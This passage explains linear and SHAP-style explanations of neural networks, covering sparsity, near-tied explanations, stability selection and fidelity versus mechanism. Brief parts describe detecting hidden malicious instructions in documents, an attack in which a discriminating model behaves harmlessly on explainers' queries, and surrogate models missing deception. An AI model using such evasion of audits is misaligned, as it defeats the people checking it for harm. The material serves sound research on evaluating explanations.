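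Ordinary least squares couldn't determine 98 weights from 32 queries. The lasso can do much better if few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each sentence in turn and counting it as relevant if the statement's probability changed by a factor of two or more. For news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was often small, even in long documents. With few queries, the lasso predicted the outputs for new deletions more accurately than least squares did.

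The penalty of 0.01 is too low to keep the list short for a reader. If sentences are coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and there are plenty of queries, the lasso is certain to remove a sentence only when it changes the log-odds by less than about 0.04. (The threshold is the penalty divided by the feature's variance, which is 1/4.) For comparison, doubling the odds raises the log-odds by about 0.7. With few queries, the lasso can't give non-zero weights to more sentences than there are queries, so the length of the list depends partly on the amount of computation, as with BIC.

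Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two language models. With 32 queries, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out at finding the sentences whose removal lowered the statement's probability. Using up to 256 queries could improve the results further. Leave-one-out needs one query per sentence, and the longest document in one dataset had 872 sentences.

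The number of top sentences to use depended on the purpose. When the researchers gave a model only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it the question again, its answers improved with 2 to 16 sentences on one dataset and 8 to 128 on another. For detecting malicious instructions hidden in a document, one sentence was usually enough, since the hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one failure, which resembles the case of z₅, an instruction to mention "10-ball" changed only a detail of a response about a pool player and ranked second or third.

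*Tokengeist* (2026) used ContextCite with the same penalty and 64 queries to trace statements through conversations with AI agents. ContextCite alone was weak at finding the earlier sources in a chain, which a method based on similarity of meaning did well. According to the paper, the likely cause is the lasso's sparsity. A penalty that works for one document may therefore be too strict when a statement depends on many steps.

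### Alternatives from 2026

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* keeps the cap but also requires an explanation to reproduce the network's output exactly for the input it explains. This requirement can worsen the overall fit. For the input whose entries are all +1, 4z₁ + 2z₂ predicts 6, while the example network outputs 8.6. The correction that lowers R² least adds about 0.87 to each weight and to the intercept, and it reduces R² over all 32 inputs from 0.898 to 0.797.

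In the paper's tests on 160 inputs to 16 neural networks, LIME never reproduced the output exactly. Its average gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.78 across datasets, on a scale from −1 to 1. LIME had a lower average error over the neighbourhood on most datasets. But the paper also measured how much the network's output differs from the explained one on inputs for which the explanation predicts no change, and there LIME did worse on 15 datasets and tied on the other. Someone predicting scores for similar applicants should care more about average error, but a reader who wants to know why one applicant got a particular score has good reason to care about the second measure.

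The paper also varied the cap from one to eight on four datasets. For its own methods, the second kind of error kept falling up to eight, so any reason to choose a lower cap has to come from the reader's needs, not from these measurements.

In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) drop the size rule, fit weighted least squares using all candidate sentences or words, and rank them by absolute weight. To save money, they query the large model once and then use a smaller open model to estimate how each deletion changes the probability of that answer. They compared the top-ranked sentences with those that people had marked as supporting the answer, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right sentences without including wrong ones. The average F1 was 0.93 with two or three candidates and 0.46 with nine to eleven. These scores don't measure fidelity to the large model, because the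 weights are fitted to the smaller model's estimates.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object that sparse linear explanations are not guaranteed to be accurate for modern models and can fail when parts of a text interact. Their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token separately. If interactions between tokens weaken quickly enough as more tokens are involved, the number of model evaluations it needs depends on the required accuracy, not on the length of the text. They prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better.

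This removes one practical reason for sparsity, which is that long texts used to need too many queries. It requires gradients, so it doesn't work for a model that the analyst can only query. Like leave-one-out, it also misses the importance of words that can stand in for each other. And a list of 6,000 accurate effects is still too long to read, so someone has to decide which to show.

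## What if several explanations fit almost equally well?

The rules for trading fit against size work best when one explanation of each size is clearly better than the rest. Often none is. If products count as features, two three-term explanations of the example network have exactly the same R² of 0.943:

- 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃
- 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂

A reader would conclude from the version with z₃ that z₃ matters and z₁ always has the same effect, but from the version with the product that z₃ doesn't matter and the effect of z₁ depends on z₂. The two versions' predictions differ by 2 on half of all inputs.

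A near-tie can also involve a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the analyst adds a feature c that has the same value as z₃ on a random 98% of inputs, like a word that nearly always appears with another. Replacing z₃ with c gives 4z₁ + 2z₂ + 0.96c and lowers R² only from 0.943 to 0.940.

Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. About 140,000 regressions can be built from five of 30 variables, and he wrote that many usually have a residual sum of squares within 1% of the lowest. Later researchers call the models within such a tolerance the Rashomon set, or near-optimal set. Which models are in the set depends on how the tolerance is measured. The explanation with c has an error 6% above the lowest (1.34 against 1.26), so a 1% limit on error would exclude it, but a limit of 0.01 on the drop in R² would include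 it.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the effect to noise in the data and says it may be weaker in problems without noise. Both near-ties above arise without any noise, so the effect can still occur when explaining a deterministic network. One of them comes from the cap on size, since an explanation with four terms can include both z₃ and z₁z₂, giving an R² of 0.988.

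Whether more queries help depends on why two explanations differ.

| Cause of the difference | Effect of more queries |
|---|---|
| Different random queries | The difference disappears, unless two features are exactly tied |
| Correlated features | The best feature becomes clear, but its near-copy still fits almost as well |
| Different settings, such as neighbourhood width | The difference remains |

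### Random queries

When an analyst uses 20 random queries to search for the best three of the example network's five original features, roughly one run in ten selects the wrong three, usually with z₄ in place of z₃. With 100 queries, this almost never happens.

Larger networks can need far more queries. In *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a recurrent neural network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, which gave LIME 600 features. They ran LIME 20 times on the same patient, with 1,000 queries per run. Only 37% of the pairs of runs ranked the same feature as most important.

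Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found similar problems with KernelSHAP, which replaces absent features with values from a sample of other cases. In one example, a neural network refused someone a loan. One run of KernelSHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the most important features, while another run on the same network and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

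On a larger credit dataset, with 100 background cases per run, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for the same type of network. Yet the distance between the two runs' lists of values, a common measure of stability, hardly ever exceeded the reference level the researchers calculated from randomly generated explanations. Small changes are enough to reorder features with similar values, so someone who plans to show readers the top three features should measure whether the top three changes between runs.

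The simplest way to measure this variation is to repeat the whole fit on fresh queries, as Poyiadzi and colleagues did 500 times at each radius. If queries are expensive, the analyst can use the bootstrap instead:

1. From the n existing queries, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Choose the features and fit the weights again.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
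4. Report how often each feature appears and the range that contains the middle 95% of its weights.

With 100 queries, the ranges for the five-feature explanation would typically be about 0.3 to 0.7 for z₄ and −0.1 to 0.3 for z₅. With 10,000 queries, the range for z₅ would narrow to about 0.08 to 0.12. The bootstrap is inappropriate if the analyst has already run every possible input, because resampling the complete table produces a range even though there is no sampling uncertainty.

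Zhou and colleagues' method, Stabilized-LIME, estimates how many queries are enough. (It is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME, despite the name.) Before adding a feature, it compares the two candidates that correlate most with the current residual. Let d be the difference between their average products with the residual, and let v be the variance, across queries, of the residual times the difference between the two features. At the 5% level, the method accepts the leading candidate if

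d > 1.645 × √(2v/n)

This means that a new set of n queries would probably put the two candidates in the same order. If the test fails, the method calculates a larger n, generates new queries and starts again. Zhou and colleagues designed the test for the lasso, but they note that a similar one would work for forward selection. Here is roughly what forward selection would need when it picks the third feature of the example network:

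| Rival to z₃ | d | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| z₄ | 0.5 | 50 |
| c | 0.04 | 600 |
| z₁z₂ | 0 | No number is enough |

Exact ties would keep the method running forever, so the user sets a maximum number of queries.

For the sepsis patient, Stabilized-LIME raised agreement on the top feature from 37% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues compared longer lists using the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top five features, the average index rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for this patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. Much of the improvement may come from extra queries, since Stabilized-LIME could use up to 100,000 and LIME had 1,000. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear explanation with a few features may be unsuitable for a network like this one, even if it is stable.

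### Correlated features

With 100 random queries, the best three-feature explanation includes c instead of z₃ about 18% of the time, if the analyst breaks exact ties at random. With 1,000 queries, it almost never does. But the explanation with c still has an R² of 0.940, so an analyst who would accept an R² 0.01 below the best for some other advantage could choose either explanation. If c always equalled z₃ in the queries, more such queries would not distinguish the two explanations, and the analyst would need queries that change one variable without the other.

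Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose a way to find features whose selection doesn't depend on one particular sample. The analyst draws a random half of the data, runs a selection method such as the lasso on it, and repeats this about 100 times. The analyst then keeps each feature selected in at least a chosen share of the runs, usually between 60% and 90%. For a neural network this takes no extra queries, because every run reuses existing ones.

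They also prove a limit on mistakes. If there are p candidates, each run selects q of them on average, and the cutoff is t, then

expected number of irrelevant features kept ≤ q² / (p(2t − 1))

With 1,000 candidate words, 10 selected per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 100/(1,000 × 0.8) = 0.125. With five candidates, three selected per run and the same cutoff, it is 2.25, which is too high to be useful. The proof assumes that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are interchangeable. Feature c breaks the second assumption because its correlation with z₃ makes it much more likely to be selected than other irrelevant features.

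Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of bacteria with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real connection between the shuffled genes and the outcome. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, all six unshuffled genes were chosen before any shuffled one.

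Stability selection can discard both of two correlated features if some runs select one and some select the other. Suppose the analyst has 100 queries to the example network and selects three features from each random half. On average, z₃ appears in about 70% of the runs and c in about 30%. A cutoff of 80% then removes both and leaves only 4z₁ + 2z₂, even though nearly every run included one or the other.

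The remedy is to count related features as a group. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest recording how often a run selects at least one member of the group. For z₃ and c, that would be nearly every run. The analyst can then report "z₃ or c" as the third feature. This is less precise than naming one word, but it accurately reflects what 100 queries can establish.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) modifies the procedure by using both halves of each random split. It also limits how many features are finally selected despite having a low chance of selection in a single run, instead of distinguishing between relevant and irrelevant features. This limit suits neural networks, where almost every feature may have some effect. In the example network, z₅ is relevant, but few people would want it in a three-feature explanation.

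### Different settings

Changing the neighbourhood width changes what the weights estimate. In Poyiadzi and colleagues' example, a weight was positive in a wide region and negative in narrower ones. More queries would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the difference in sign.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, propose a rule for choosing the neighbourhood's width. On a simple curve, they found that wider neighbourhoods gave more stable weights but a lower R². The user therefore sets a minimum R², and OptiLIME searches for the widest neighbourhood that reaches it.

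OptiLIME, with a target R² of 0.9, was used to explain individual predictions of a model that estimates the risk of death from 79 features. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but by only 0.79 for a 49-year-old. This difference doesn't show that the explanations are unstable, because they describe different people and the model need not treat age the same way for both. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

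The rule gives a sensible reason for choosing one width over another, but stability and fit conflict only when the number of queries is fixed. A narrow neighbourhood gives unstable weights because only a few queries have much influence on the fit. Running more queries, or drawing them nearby as Tan and colleagues do, makes the weights stable without widening the neighbourhood. When it is easy to run more queries, the better reason for a wide neighbourhood is that the explanation covers more inputs. R² also doesn't always rise as the neighbourhood narrows, as we saw with the example network.

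The same issue affects comparisons between explanation methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which methods that people often treat as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5. The paper replies that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so there was no reason to expect agreement. It recommends three checks before anyone reports a disagreement:

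1. Do both methods explain the same output, using the same features?
2. Do they treat missing features in the same way and use the same baseline?
3. How far is each result from what the same method gives with many more queries?

For two linear explanations, the second check should also cover the neighbourhood width.

*GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the input space where different explanations agree. This would break the exact tie in the example network. When z₂ = +1, the product z₁z₂ equals z₁, so it adds nothing once z₁ is in the explanation, and z₃ becomes the clear next choice. *GRANITE* also shows that dependence between features can make explanations disagree even without interactions.

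Disagreement is harder to interpret when the explanations describe different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of models that gave the same predictions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. The paper argues that if features interact, explanations of tree-based and linear models will still differ even with unlimited data.

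This is a problem for a bank that has to choose a model and then give customers reasons. Both explanations could still be correct, however, because the models only had to agree on a yes/no answer. For example, a model that computed 4z₁ would have the same output sign as the example network on 30 of the 32 inputs, but a correct explanation of that model would mention only z₁.

### Stable but wrong

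A rule that always selects z₃, z₄ and z₅ is perfectly stable, with a Jaccard index of 1 for every pair of runs, but its R² is 0.057 even with the best weights. An analyst can also make any random method repeatable by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't improve the explanation.

*DLIME* (2019) removes the randomness by grouping the training data into clusters and fitting the regression to the cluster that matches the input, rather than to random queries. The paper reports more stable explanations than LIME's on three medical datasets, but any deterministic method would be more stable. Visani and colleagues object that DLIME may describe the model badly where there are few training points.

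Hwang and colleagues measured stability and accuracy separately. Replacing KernelSHAP's random background cases with a few cluster averages greatly reduced the variation between runs. The researchers then compared each explanation with one that used all the training data as background. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed from this reference by more than the researchers' threshold in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages and 6% with random cases. The researchers point out that cluster averages define a different quantity, so 89% isn't strictly an error rate. But a user who wanted the quantity defined by the full data would have done better with random cases, despite the greater variation between runs.

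In another example, Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on each point they tested in artificial data, and at the default width it often favoured features outside the local rule. Repeating LIME at that width would only have made a user more confident in the wrong features.

Instability is still a useful warning. If two runs with the same settings select different features, either the features are nearly tied or there are too few queries. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because runs can agree on an explanation that fits poorly. The analyst should check R² on new queries before counting stability in an explanation's favor.

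### Averaging the explanations or listing them

Averaging explanations that disagree often improves the fit. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals that averaged many four-variable logistic regressions, each fitted to resampled data. The average was more accurate and more stable than a single four-variable regression.

But an average of sparse explanations is usually less sparse. Averaging the two tied explanations of the example network gives

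4z₁ + 2z₂ + 0.5z₃ + 0.5z₁z₂

This has an R² of 0.966, higher than either original's 0.943, but it uses four terms. An analyst willing to show four terms should refit them, which restores the last two weights to 1 and raises R² to 0.988.

Averages also hide disagreement between explanations. An average weight of 0.5 on z₃ could mean that z₃ has a weight of 0.5 in every explanation, or that it has a weight of 1 in half of them and is left out of the rest. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the standard deviation of each averaged value, or how often each feature is among the top few.

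The alternative is to list every explanation within the tolerance. Liu and Lodi show how to do this for sparse linear models with a small change to branch and bound. Their version discards a branch only when nothing in it can come within the tolerance, so it keeps some branches that can't beat the best explanation found so far.

For example, suppose the candidates are z₁ to z₅, c and z₁z₂, which form 35 sets of three, and the analyst accepts any error up to 10% above the lowest. The limit is 1.26 × 1.1 = 1.39. Leaving out z₁ makes the error at least 16, and leaving out z₂ makes it at least 4, so every acceptable set contains both. That leaves five sets to check, and three of them qualify:

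| Third feature | MSE | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| z₃ | 1.26 | Yes |
| z₁z₂ | 1.26 | Yes |
| c | 1.34 | Yes |
| z₄ | 2.01 | No |
| z₅ | 2.25 | No |

This list shows that z₁ and z₂ are secure and the third feature is not, which no single explanation would reveal.

With many correlated features, the list can become too long to compute or read. Liu and Lodi's program can stop at the best N explanations. Vidal and Ferry describe how to calculate the extremes of the set without listing its members. If the analyst accepts a loss of 0.01 in R² and keeps z₁, z₂ and z₃, the weight on z₁ can range from 3.53 to 4.47 while the other two stay at their best values. The weight on z₃ can range from 0.53 to 1.47, or be zero if another feature takes its place.

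Near-ties also give the analyst some freedom. Rudin argues that when many different models perform well, at least one is likely to be simple. Similarly, an analyst with several equally good explanations can choose the one readers will find easiest to use, which for most people would be 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃. The analyst should still tell readers that z₁z₂ could replace z₃ with no loss of fit, since otherwise they may conclude that the effect of z₁ never depends on z₂.

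## Does a well-fitting explanation show how the network works?

When several explanations fit almost equally well, they cannot all describe what the network does inside. Even a single clear winner may not. A reader who sees a high R² might conclude any of three things about an explanation:

- it predicts the network's outputs on similar inputs
- it captures what makes the network accurate
- it names what the network computes with

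R² on new queries directly measures only how well an explanation predicts the network's outputs. An explanation can fit almost perfectly and still not show where the network's accuracy comes from or how the network works.

### Similar inputs and different ones

An explanation that predicts well on a test may predict poorly on inputs unlike those in the test. Over all 32 inputs of the example network, 4z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ has an R² of 0.943. On the eight inputs where z₁ and z₂ are both +1, its R² is exactly 0. The network's output there is 7 + z₃ + 0.5z₄ + 0.1z₅, while the explanation predicts 6 + z₃. The explanation has the correct coefficient for z₃, but its predictions are too low by 1 on average, so always predicting 7 would fit equally well.

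Eshbaugh tested a linear explanation of a network that predicts Californian house prices, including on homes unlike those in its training data. The network learned only from homes in the middle 80% of the income range. The explanation matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 on homes in that range and on the 10% with the highest incomes, but only 0.289 on the 10% with the lowest. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly nonlinear for low-income homes. That may be right, but R² would also fall if the network's predicted prices varied less for those homes.

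Other simplified models have the same weakness. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) simplified parts of networks' internal representations and found that the resulting models matched the originals less closely on unfamiliar data, such as code in programming languages absent from the training data. *Position* (2026) therefore recommends testing an explanation on data where the supposed mechanism still works but rival shortcuts don't.

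### What makes the network accurate

In Eshbaugh's insurance data, the network predicted the true costs better than an ordinary linear regression (R² of 0.87 against 0.78). The linear explanation matched the network's output with an R² of 0.92, but it can't account for the network's advantage over the regression, because it is linear too. Any accuracy the network gains from curves and interactions must come from the 8% of its output variance that the explanation misses. In the example network, the explanation misses the product z₁z₂.

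The explanation predicted the true costs even less well than the ordinary regression did (0.67 against 0.78), but for a different reason. When least squares fits both models to the same data, the gap between them equals the part of the network's error that a linear function of the features could predict. Here that would be 0.11 of the network's 0.13, so a linear correction would remove most of its error. This would be surprising for a well-trained network, so the size of the gap may depend on how the data were split.

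A low R² at least gives readers a reason to distrust an explanation. When Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve x sin(x), the network had an R² of 0.98 on the true values, but the linear explanation had an R² of about −0.01 on both the network's outputs and the true values. The insurance explanation is more likely to mislead readers because its R² of 0.92 looks reassuring.

Fidelity also doesn't show whether the network or its explanation predicts actual outcomes better. In a house-price example, the explanation matched the network about equally well for middle and highest incomes, but its RMSE on actual prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 lower for the highest incomes. The network's own RMSE had risen from 0.519 to 0.927, and the linear explanation happened to extrapolate better.

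### When one feature takes credit for another

A weight can also be a poor guide to what the network does with a feature. The features of the example network have been independent so far. Suppose instead that z₁ and z₂ agree on 75% of inputs, which gives them a correlation of 0.5, and that each is still +1 half the time. The best one-feature explanation is then

5z₁ + 0.5

The weight on z₁ is 5, although its coefficient in the network is 4. When z₁ rises by one, z₂ rises by 0.5 on average, and each unit of z₂ adds 2 to the output. The weight is therefore 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5.

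This explanation has an R² of 0.833, compared with 0.719 for the best one when the features are independent. Changing the weight back to 4 would lower R² to 0.800. The correlation improves the fit but makes the weight a less accurate description of how the network uses z₁.

Omitting a feature can also hide another feature's effect or reverse its apparent sign. Raising z₂ raises this network's output whatever the values of the other features. But if z₂ is the only feature in the explanation, its weight is 2 + 4r, where r is its correlation with z₁. The weight is zero at r = −0.5 and −1 at r = −0.75.

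Including both features restores the weights of 4 and 2, so a cap on an explanation's size can distort the remaining weights as well as remove small ones. To include the missing feature, the analyst must have measured it, which is often difficult outside an artificial example.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) used 61 measurable features of writing to explain networks that score school essays. For each of three essay questions, they trained one network to score expression and another to score conventions, such as grammar and punctuation. Random forests fitted to the networks' scores had R² values of 0.81 to 0.95 on held-out essays. Linear regressions on groups of features had R² values of 0.26 to 0.86, even on the essays used to fit them.

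In all six random forests, the most important feature was a measure of cohesion, which combined the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. This is odd for a network that is supposed to score conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible reasons, which their data can't separate:

- the network really does reward cohesion
- their grammar features, which were simple rule-based checks, are too crude
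- their list of features that count as conventions is incomplete

If the grammar features are too crude, the explanation could attribute the effect of grammar to cohesion, just as the effect of z₂ is attributed to z₁, because students who write well-connected essays probably also make fewer mistakes. More essays of the same kind wouldn't show whether this is happening. A better test would be to add grammatical mistakes to existing essays without changing their cohesion and run the network again.

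### Observing a feature or setting it

The weights of 5 and 4 measure different things about z₁. The average output is 5.5 among inputs where z₁ is +1 and −4.5 among those where it is −1, a difference of 10, or 5 per unit. If an analyst instead sets z₁ to +1 and then to −1 on every input, without changing z₂, the average output goes from 4 to −4, a difference of 8, or 4 per unit.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) apply this distinction between observation and intervention to SHAP values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that an explanation of a model should use intervention. The inputs of a program cause its output, so the analyst can work out the effect of changing an input without knowing how the features affect one another in the world.

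In their example, the model's output is x₁, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When x₁ is 1, the output is 0.5 above average. SHAP values based on observation give each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores x₂. SHAP values based on intervention give x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the better choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their SHAP values and set the features to their average values in that order. Following the rankings based on intervention lowered the predicted risk much more than following those based on observation, because changing a feature that merely correlates with one the model uses does not change the model's output.

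SHAP values based on observation worked better when the goal was to learn about the world. In one test, researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and it may pick the wrong one. The SHAP values spread the credit over the group, so their ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

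For a linear explanation, the choice depends on the queries. A regression on real inputs, like Eshbaugh's, reflects the correlations in the data. If the analyst instead sets each feature by a separate coin toss, z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated in the queries, and z₁ gets a weight of 4 even when z₂ is left out.

Some random queries lack this advantage. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the number of words to keep at random, then drew the words. If every number from none to all is equally likely, any two words have a correlation of 1/3, because a query that keeps one word probably keeps many others. Without nearness weights, a one-feature explanation of the example network would then give z₁ a weight of 5.2.

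### Inputs that never occur

Setting features separately can produce inputs that couldn't occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Chen and colleagues cite the objection that intervention tests the model on these "impossible data points".

Inputs that don't occur in real data are sometimes the only way to find out what a network uses. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are always equal in real data. A network that computes 6z₁ and one that computes 4z₁ + 2z₂ then give the same output for every real input, and their outputs differ only when z₁ and z₂ differ. This difference doesn't matter for predicting outputs on real inputs, but it does matter for finding out whether the network uses z₂.

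However, the outputs for unnatural inputs are hard to interpret. The network never learned from anything like them, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the network's output may fall because the whole input is strange, rather than because the missing feature mattered. One control is to remove the highest-ranked features from all the data, train a new network and check whether its accuracy falls more than when random features are removed. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different network. If z₂ is a copy of z₁, the new network can use z₂ when z₁ is gone, so its accuracy won't fall even if the original network relied entirely on z₁.

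A dishonest developer can also exploit unnatural queries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP. Their model discriminates against real people but behaves harmlessly on the unnatural queries that these methods generate, so the explanations look harmless. An analyst should therefore check fidelity on real inputs as well as on random queries.

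### Tests where the answer is known

If researchers already know which features a model uses, they can check whether an explanation includes them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with reviews of books and DVDs. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most 10 words in any review, and used LIME to pick 10 words. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used.

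This was good evidence that LIME could recover the features of small models, but it was a fairly easy test. A logistic regression is already linear in its log-odds, and the score didn't penalize LIME for including extra words. The result doesn't show that LIME would do as well on a neural network with many interacting features.

Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each prompt contained 50 points (x, y) and a new value u. The network had to predict y at u by fitting a straight line to the points, for which the exact formula is

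prediction = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y, V is the variance of x, and C is the covariance of x and y. Hagiwara then fitted a linear regression to the trained network's outputs on 1,000 new prompts, using nine features that included ȳ, (C/V)u and (C/V)x̄. The R² was 0.99997. The weights on these three features were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and no other weight exceeded 0.02 in absolute value.

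The regression therefore found the correct formula. But Hagiwara had trained the network to reproduce this formula's results, and the network's average squared error was only 0.00006. The regression would give nearly the same weights for any network that accurate, however the network worked inside.

Almost all of the network's output came from two parts of its final layer, and both contained quantities that aren't in the formula. For example, ȳ/V had a weight of 0.72 in one part and −0.72 in the other, so it canceled out when the network added them.

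Hagiwara had also worked out how such a network could divide by V using layer normalization, a standard rescaling step. If a network works this way, the rescaling should closely follow 1/V. The correlation between them was above 0.9 in only two of ten training runs. In another run it was 0.46, yet that network's average error (0.000090) was slightly lower than that of one of the two high-correlation networks (0.000109). A regression on the outputs would hardly distinguish these networks.

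### Same outputs, different workings

The example network can also work in more than one way. The version in the first section computes the product z₁z₂ as r(z₁ + z₂) + r(−z₁ − z₂) − 1, using units that are active when the two features agree. Another version could use

1 − r(z₁ − z₂) − r(z₂ − z₁)

These units are active when the features differ. Both versions give the same output for all 32 inputs, so any regression on those inputs produces the same explanation for both. Their outputs differ only when the features take intermediate values. For example, if every feature is 0, the original version outputs −1 and the new one outputs +1.

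*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a simplified model may closely match a network's internal activity without working in the same way. Researchers could therefore find no signs of deception in the simplified model even though the original network contains them.

Even models that usually agree can rely on different parts of a text. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes/no questions about short passages. The median squared correlation between two models' log-odds was 0.72. It fell to 0.45 for the changes in log-odds caused by deleting one sentence at a time, and to 0.17 for those caused by deleting single words.

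Much of the agreement on outputs came from the models giving high log-odds when the right answer was yes and low log-odds when it was no. Among questions with the answer yes, the median was 0.50 for the outputs and 0.43 for the effects of deleting sentences, so most of the gap disappeared. Similarly, if a classifier's outputs form two clusters, a linear explanation can get a high R² by separating the clusters, even if it predicts little within each one. Calculating R² separately for each cluster would reveal this.

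### Changing the network itself

Researchers with access to a network's internal activity can test an explanation by changing that activity. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of 32,768 features, most of them inactive at any time.

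They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then scored each feature's contribution to the classifiers' outputs with SHAP and two gradient-based methods. To measure a feature's actual effect on GPT-2, they switched the feature off (ablation) or increased its activity (steering) and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

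For the neural classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. In the main steering test of 116 features, the rankings correlated with the size of the actual effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods significantly predicted the direction of the effects. The methods' agreement was therefore poor evidence that they had found the features that mattered in GPT-2.

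The study's design may explain some of this failure. SHAP explained the classifiers, which labelled about three quarters of the reviews correctly, but the study measured the interventions' effects on GPT-2's choice of words. The test of direction also averaged each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 reviews. For the linear classifier, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 reference reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly chance and its sign means little. The linear classifier's weights alone matched the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

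Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above a randomly chosen other feature about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, which makes each one hard to detect.

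### When prediction is enough

Some uses of an explanation don't depend on how the network works. Someone who sees only z₁ and wants to guess the network's output should use 5z₁ + 0.5, as long as z₁ and z₂ keep the same correlation. Similarly, an engineer replacing a slow network with a faster substitute needs only accurate predictions on the inputs the substitute will receive.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that small language models often predicted the behaviour of much larger ones well, even on two tasks where the small models did no better than random guessing. The small models were useful for forecasting the large models' results on those tasks, even though they were clearly not solving them in the same way.

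An explanation can also help with debugging before anyone has proved it right. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, and asked how the classifier told the animals apart. Twelve students mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the whole group saw LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. A developer can test such a suspicion by changing a photograph's background and running the classifier again.

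An explanation that predicts a network's output well can still mislead someone who plans to change an input. Suppose the correlated version of the example network scores loan applications, and an applicant can change z₁ from −1 to +1. The explanation 5z₁ + 0.5 suggests that the score will rise by 10. If z₂ stays the same, the score rises by 10 for applicants with z₂ = +1 but by only 6 for those with z₂ = −1. Three quarters of the applicants with z₁ = −1 also have z₂ = −1, so the average rise from the change is 7.
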